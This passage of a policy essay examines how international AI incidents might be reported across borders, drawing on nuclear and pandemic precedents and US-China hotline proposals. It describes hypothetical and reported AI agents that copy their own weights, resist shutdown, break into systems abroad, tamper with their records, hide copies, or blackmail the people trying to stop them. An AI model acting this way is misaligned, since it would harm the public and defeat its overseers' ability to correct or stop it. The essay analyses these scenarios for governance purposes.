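China's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. It is unclear whether the rules would cover an AI agent that did all its damage abroad. If they did, Beijing could learn of an accident days before Washington would learn of a similar one, but Beijing would not have to tell anyone. A 2021 regulation even forbids giving details of undisclosed software vulnerabilities to foreigners other than the maker of the affected product.

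### When should a warning cross a border?

Gomez and colleagues propose eight questions for deciding which incidents need an international response. An incident can have one of three outcomes: escalation, which calls for an international response; an alert, which offers other countries information or support; or no action.

1. Was AI a cause? If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays under review while investigators look further.
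2. Is the system within scope? The proposal excludes no field, including the military.
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation? Three events do: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the uncontained theft of the weights of a model that would make misuse much easier; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.
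4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? Incidents with a shared cause count together if they fall within about 30 days for a common technical fault, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has any of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, reached level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale? If so, the incident escalates.
6. Does its spread require an international response? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions is enough. So is harm still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it needs action in another country.
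7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others that require them to coordinate?
8. Was there a near miss that revealed a danger to other developers or countries? If so, it leads to an alert.

The third question resembles a rule for epidemics that requires governments to report even one case of smallpox to WHO. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (2026) argues against waiting for confirmed harm, on the grounds that there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole danger. Another advantage of an automatic trigger is that it leaves officials less room to weigh the reporting penalty before they speak.

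Suppose a Californian company is testing an agent built on one of its commercial models. On Monday morning the agent copies itself, weights included, to rented servers, and engineers cannot find every copy. By Tuesday night it has disrupted hospital appointments in France, a port in Brazil and a payments company in Japan. Nobody has been hurt.

AI was clearly a cause and the system is in scope, so the outcome depends on the third question. The company cannot confirm that it can shut the agent down, so the incident escalates on Monday, before the three countries notice anything.

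If the company had deleted every copy on Tuesday, the third question might not have applied. The harm would probably be below level 4, but the incident would still escalate at the sixth question because it had harmed more than one country. If the agent had entered the same systems but been stopped before doing any harm, the result would be an alert. OpenAI's entry into Australia's Medicare portal looks most like this last case.

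Current law would produce a much slower warning. Since nobody was hurt, California might receive no report unless the agent had deceived its developer. The EU's code treats a model's copying of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office should receive a report by Saturday. It should receive one by Wednesday if the company knew at once that critical infrastructure was at serious risk of lasting disruption. Brazil and Japan would have to rely on reports from their own victims, or on someone choosing to tell them.

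Gomez and colleagues tried their questions on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. This is a useful check on whether the questions make sense, but the researchers already knew how the cases had turned out, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They also set aside a case about Israel's military targeting systems as out of scope, which seems inconsistent with a proposal that excludes no field.

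A bigger problem is that only the developer has the information needed to answer the most important question. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and think it justifies mandatory reporting, since developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to reveal them. They do not specify which institution would receive the reports.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

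Most proposals for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, involve a direct line. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress put an "AI red phone" first among five steps it wanted from the September talks. It also wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from Chinese state television. Lucy Luo, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that an AI hotline must fix the faults of earlier hotlines and suit the demands of the most advanced AI.

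Speed is one reason for a dedicated line. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe how an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave the US or Chinese government only minutes to decide how to respond. The person who answers must also understand the problem. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists expertise among the gaps in existing links, along with speed, protocols and resilience. The accident could also begin in another country. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a hypothetical case in which China learns that a laboratory in a third state has trained a system that is gathering money and trying to enter critical infrastructure.

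The United States and China announced a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on one between their defence establishments in 2008, according to War on the Rocks, an online security journal. But China has often failed to answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the hotlines, they had rung in an empty room.

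Chinese officers generally cannot speak for their government until party leaders have agreed on a position, which can take longer than the emergency itself. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. That worry matters less for an AI laboratory accident, because a warning about a runaway agent would give those forces no reason to take such risks. Slow decisions by party leaders, however, would be as much of a problem in an AI accident as in one involving aircraft.

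The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, may be a better model. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the centres operate around the clock and thinks an AI channel could follow their example if it avoids their limitations. The centres exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so their staff know the system works before a crisis. But politics can interrupt these exchanges, as when Russia stopped sending most of its notices under the New START arms treaty in 2023.

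An AI channel could carry routine messages too. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes that the two countries share limited information about emerging threats and about how they test models for dangerous abilities, including evading human control. He doesn't expect them to trust each other's promises. But officials who talk regularly can tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which would also help them judge a warning.

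The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September still lacks a public definition of a reportable incident. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but it gives no further information about the channel.

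### The Paris Call

The Paris Call promises shared alerts, and companies signed it as well as governments. OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft could therefore warn Paris without going through the US government, which did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory has to judge for itself what is serious and when to tell others. It would therefore not have ruled out OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

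### Would China hide an accident?

In their 2023 Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that an AI accident in China was especially dangerous because the government had a record of mishandling and concealing disasters. Its handling of SARS and COVID-19 supports their argument. Chinese officials also control the press, and a company there would find it hard to defy an order to keep quiet.

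But companies in open societies hide security breaches too. In 2016 Uber paid hackers $100,000 and kept quiet for a year about a breach that exposed the data of 57 million people. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

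The clearest difference is that secrets last longer in China than in the United States. Journalists, courts and former employees can expose an American company, whereas Chinese police reprimanded a doctor who warned colleagues about a virus. Such exposure helps hold people responsible later, but it is less useful as a warning, because the public did not hear about OpenAI's breach for more than a year, and a runaway agent could cross the world in hours.

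Little of this evidence comes from AI accidents. Nobody knows of a serious one in China, so the case against its government rests on epidemics, while the American examples are mostly ordinary data breaches. Each country also suspects the other. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably expect an uncontrollable system to come from an American laboratory under pressure from competitors and investors.

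### Finding out without being told

Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident without Moscow's help, because the mixture of radioactive elements in the fallout pointed to a reactor. For AI, the nearest equivalent to Sweden is a victim's own security team, such as Hugging Face's. National cyber agencies and cloud companies can see more, since they can compare attacks on many organisations in several countries.

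Researchers can also detect attacks by AI agents with honeypots, deliberately vulnerable servers that attract attackers and record what they do. Palisade Research began running honeypots in 2024. It uses hidden instructions and response times to help tell AI agents from humans and simpler programs. A large network of these servers could give early warning of an agent that was attacking widely, but it would miss one that targeted only a particular bank.

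Some harms leave no trace at the developer. Gomez and colleagues describe a group of Russian influence campaigns that produced no signal in any AI company's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and people who audit the media found the campaigns.

None of these methods reliably identifies the source. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI had to find the answer in its own records. A foreign government that detected an attack might have the same problem and more reason to suspect a hostile state.

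Governments could reduce that danger by giving one another a right to ask, like the one WHO has when it hears rumours of an outbreak. A country could send technical details of an intrusion to the states with leading developers, and those states would have to get an answer from their companies by a fixed deadline. A state could lie, but it would risk a second scandal if the truth came out. The rule would work worst for open models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer would have no records to check.

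## Would an AI accident follow the pattern of these disasters?

Several well-known people expect an AI "Chernobyl", but most are thinking of how large the disaster would be or how governments would react, not of which country would suffer most.

### What people mean by an AI Chernobyl

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the Guardian in November 2026, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." According to Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (2026), Hinton imagines AI systems attacking the electricity supply, alone or on someone's orders, and bringing down power grids or the world financial system for some time. In his scenario, people could recover, but world leaders would take the attack as a warning. If such an attack brought down the financial system, most of the damage might fall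 outside the state of origin.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the chief executive of a leading AI company expects no effective regulation until there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The executive considers that the best case, Gardels writes in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, because the alternative is a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Russell gave the same account in Delhi, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. But the treaties that followed Chernobyl set no safety standards for reactors.

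Others fear that governments and voters would react too strongly. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from a Washington think tank, warns that a large AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its rivals. It links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Other causes, such as cheap oil, probably explain part of these declines. Although Chernobyl happened in the Soviet Union, the slowdown that followed was greatest in democracies, which suggests that the backlash need not be worst in the state of origin. A Chinese AI disaster might therefore set back American developers more than Chinese ones.

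A more modest comparison is between the causes of these disasters and those of a possible AI accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security policy proposal, names Bhopal and Chernobyl as disasters that better safeguards could have helped prevent. *Invisible Risk* (Saarinen, 2026) blames Chernobyl on design flaws, overconfident operators, organisational culture and political pressure, and says AI development has the same problems. This comparison is easier to defend because similar mistakes can lead to very different disasters, but that also means it cannot show where the harm from an AI accident would fall.

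### The case against nuclear comparisons

Critics of nuclear comparisons mostly have weapons in mind. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that bombs need special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, while AI is mostly software and hard to contain. Writing three years before OpenAI's agents broke into another company, they also said there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

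Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that private companies lead AI development. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts one parallel, between an American president's power to launch nuclear weapons alone and a chief executive's power to release a powerful model. But a bomb does its damage directly, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it.

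*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause, rather than to the war itself. Nuclear winter could starve people in countries that no bomb had hit, so this comparison also suggests that an AI disaster would not mainly hurt its state of origin.

History is still useful despite these objections. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. For example, it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The same approach works for accidents, where it means asking which features determined where the harm fell and how governments behaved, and whether an AI accident would share those features.

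### How the features compare

| Feature | Chernobyl | Bhopal | COVID-19 | 1918 influenza | Serious AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm fades with distance | Unevenly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cause copies itself | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Source is easy to trace | Yes | Yes | Country known, cause disputed | No | Often not |
| Private company holds the evidence | No | Partly | No | No | Usually |
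| Accident reveals an ability rivals want | No | No | No | No | Often |
| Cause can resist the response | No | No | Only by mutating | Only by mutating | Possibly |

Harm from software depends more on who uses it than on distance. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It grounded flights in the United States and disrupted doctors' surgeries in Britain, but China largely escaped because few organisations there used the product. If two rival powers used entirely separate software, an accident in one could leave the other almost unaffected. At present, many American companies use Chinese models, while the leading American developers have kept their services out of China. A hidden fault in a Chinese model could therefore do more harm in the United States than a fault in an American model could do in China.

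A runaway AI model couldn't copy itself as easily as a virus does, because it needs expensive chips, most of which are in large data centres whose owners could switch them off. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent that steals money, as North Korea's hackers do, and spreads copies of itself across many data centres. It could also write small malicious programs that run on ordinary computers. Open models would be the hardest to stop. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell thinks nobody can contain such software once it is released, and suggests building a permanent security lock into chips. Copying would also make early damage counts misleading, as they were for COVID-19, and a computer program could spread abroad in hours.

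Unlike Chernobyl's fallout, an intrusion by an AI agent may leave no clue to its source. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attackers who expect to stay anonymous are harder to deter, and that doubt about who is responsible could lead to a serious conflict between great powers. A government could also mistake its own accident for a rival's attack. Training an AI model gives unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong, so sabotage and ordinary faults can be hard to tell apart.

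At Bhopal, most of the evidence was in India, where investigators could reach it. After an AI accident, the developer might have nearly all the evidence, including the model and the record of what it did, so a country with thousands of victims could have almost none of its own.

An AI agent that escaped from a secure network and shut down a power grid would demonstrate abilities that armed forces want, whereas nobody wanted to copy Chernobyl's exploding reactor. This military interest is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep a promise to pause AI development when models became dangerous. The state of origin would have a military reason to hide the details, as governments at war did with influenza in 1918. Offers of help could also look like spying. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation in which Jeffrey Ding found that sharing complex safety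 technology takes a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Past disasters are least useful as a guide to how a cause might resist the response. Fallout does not react to a clean-up crew, and a virus mutates without a plan. A capable AI agent could hide copies of itself, look for a way around each countermeasure, or blackmail the people trying to stop it. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July accident had already shown interest in tampering with their records. In past disasters, responders could publish their plans without making the hazard harder to contain. If an AI system could read the plans for containing it, governments might have to choose between informing the public and keeping those plans secret.

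### A failure confined to one country

Suppose an AI system that manages a country's power grid fails and cuts off electricity for two weeks, but no other country depends on that grid. Of the four main cases, this is most like Chernobyl. It is even more like Kyshtym, because there would be no fallout to alert neighbouring countries.

The government could hide the cause of the blackout, though not the blackout itself. Blaming a storm or a careless operator would protect its AI exports and conceal a weakness from its enemies. The government would also gain little from asking for foreign help, because the developer would understand the system best. We should therefore expect it to admit the blackout at once and the role of AI much later, if at all. In 1986, Soviet officials similarly blamed Chernobyl's operators more than the reactor's design. In a country with a free press and independent courts,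 the truth would probably come out sooner.

Most bystander states would expect no harm, so they would probably offer sympathy and modest aid, and some would promote their own AI products as safer. Any state that used the same model on its own grid would be exposed to the same flaw and would want full details. It is fairly safe to predict that no new treaty would follow, because Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Three Mile Island did not lead to one. The originating government's honesty is harder to predict, because it would depend on the country's institutions and on whether the army ran the system.

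### An attack that spreads by itself

An AI agent might instead escape from a laboratory and release a program that copies itself from computer to computer and destroys files. Investigators might be able to identify the country where it began, as with COVID-19, or they might not, as with the 1918 influenza.

A deliberate attack shows how such a program can spread. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, which wiped computers. Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, but the malware also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. A former White House official put the damage at more than $10 billion.

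The developer would see the problem first and would probably try to contain the program quietly, hoping to fix it without a scandal. Its government might not know yet. Other states would block internet traffic from the country they suspected, much as they closed their borders in 2020. Once the program had spread widely, nearly every government would have a strong reason to cooperate. Sharing a software fix should be easier than sharing vaccines, since a fix costs almost nothing to copy. But governments sometimes keep software flaws secret to spy through them. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for years.

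The origin share would probably fall quickly, but how governments would react is much less certain. In 2020 leaders had weeks to identify the threat, and no government mistook the virus for the start of a war. A program that was shutting down hospitals and power stations could be mistaken for an act of war, and leaders would have far less time to check.

### A foreign service that fails

Suppose hospitals in Kenya set drug doses using an AI service that an American company runs from a data centre in Virginia, and the service starts recommending dangerous doses after an update. The victims and the company would be in different countries, as at Bhopal.

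The US government would probably leave the matter to the company and the courts. The company's offer would depend partly on what it could lose in Kenya. OpenAI apologised quickly to Australia, but Australia is a rich market. Kenya would have less influence, though it could still ban the service or require hospitals to use servers inside the country, and rival developers would offer replacements.

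One difference from Bhopal is that an AI company usually sells the same model at home and abroad. If the faulty update also harmed Americans, US regulators would have a reason to demand a repair, which would help Kenyan patients too. Compensation would be harder for those patients to get. Klyman and Piliero suggest holding countries responsible for their companies' AI systems, as the Outer Space Treaty does for private activities in space, so that governments have a reason to control them.

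This prediction is the safest of the three, because each company's business interests abroad seem to have shaped its response to Bhopal, Seveso and the Medicare breach. But all three companies were Western. A Chinese developer with close ties to its government might get more protection at home, or face more pressure to settle quickly.

### Does it matter who suffers first?

People could eventually regain control after any of these accidents, but Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about accidents in which they could not. They argue that a state that loses control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states", largely because of what could happen if AI systems did AI research by themselves. Suppose developers made 10,000 copies of a system that did world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take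 a year. People might be unable to check the work, and the result could be a system too capable to contain. If they had no second chance to regain control, it would hardly matter whether the first damage was in California or Shanghai.

Hinton also sees a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity, as Kennedy reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). The pandemic gives this side some support, because governments that judged COVID-19 by its first two months badly underestimated the danger to themselves. A shared danger also gives rivals something to discuss. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe presenting the risk of losing control of AI to researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing that April. They left convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue.

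The opposing view is that governments act on the losses they expect their own country to suffer, so unequal harm weakens cooperation. The US government's silence about Kyshtym and the rejection of binding reactor rules after Fukushima both fit this view. Any AI accidents that come before a severe loss of control are likely to be smaller and more local, and each one could strengthen the impression that such accidents are mainly a problem for other countries.

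Even governments that believed the danger was severe might accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think officials could tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the first atomic test would be too dangerous if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. Fear of a rival's project could also lead to sabotage instead of cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter reckless projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

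An invented example helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an accident that people can contain does 90 units of harm to the country that built the system and 10 to its rival, while a severe loss of control does 10,000 units to each. If q is the chance that an accident becomes severe, the expected losses are:

Builder: 90 × (1 − q) + 10,000 × q

Rival: 10 × (1 − q) + 10,000 × q

If q is 0.01%, the builder expects to lose about 91 units and the rival about 11. If q is 5%, their expected losses are nearly equal, at about 586 for the builder and 510 for the rival. The rival's expected loss reaches half the builder's when q is about 0.7%.

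The two positions therefore differ more over how likely and how bad a severe loss of control would be than over whether governments are selfish. A government that thinks such a loss of control is fairly likely can treat the danger as shared, as Roussel and colleagues do in their model. A government that considers it science fiction will look at the smaller accidents and see unequal harm.

For now the second position describes governments better. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, but not to limits on their own developers. Several works that Hatz reviewed point out that nothing has yet created a consensus on AI risk like the one that followed Hiroshima. One also argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The first position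 could still be right about the danger, and if so, governments are repeating the mistake they made in February 2020.

### Safety efforts that do not need equal exposure

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", a way to make progress without settling this dispute. Each country would make its AI systems safer, whatever the other did, because its own security requires it. The most important decisions would be domestic. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) also considers governing AI at home more urgent than building international frameworks.

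Unequal harm can help this approach. If 90% of the harm from a country's AI accidents would fall on its own people, its government has a strong reason to prevent them even without any promise from abroad. The other country might still share safety methods if they were cheap and revealed little. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use. During the Cold War, according to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon.

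Sheehan opposes giving China access to American chips in return for more work on AI safety. Making AI safe takes a sustained effort, and he thinks a government that saw it as a concession would do it half-heartedly. China has already introduced mandatory registration and testing of AI models without an international agreement. But its early rules were mainly about controlling information online, so they are weak evidence that it would take equal care to avoid losing control of an AI system.

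Parallel efforts would work least well for accidents that mainly hurt other countries. If a country's AI might release a self-spreading program, its government could have too little reason to prevent it, just as Switzerland had too little reason to prevent pollution of the Rhine. National self-interest also includes winning the AI race, so a government that fears its rival more than its own laboratories may cut safety tests even if its own people would be the first to suffer. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough. Governments acting out of self-interest are especially unlikely to warn other countries promptly, because of the reporting penalty.
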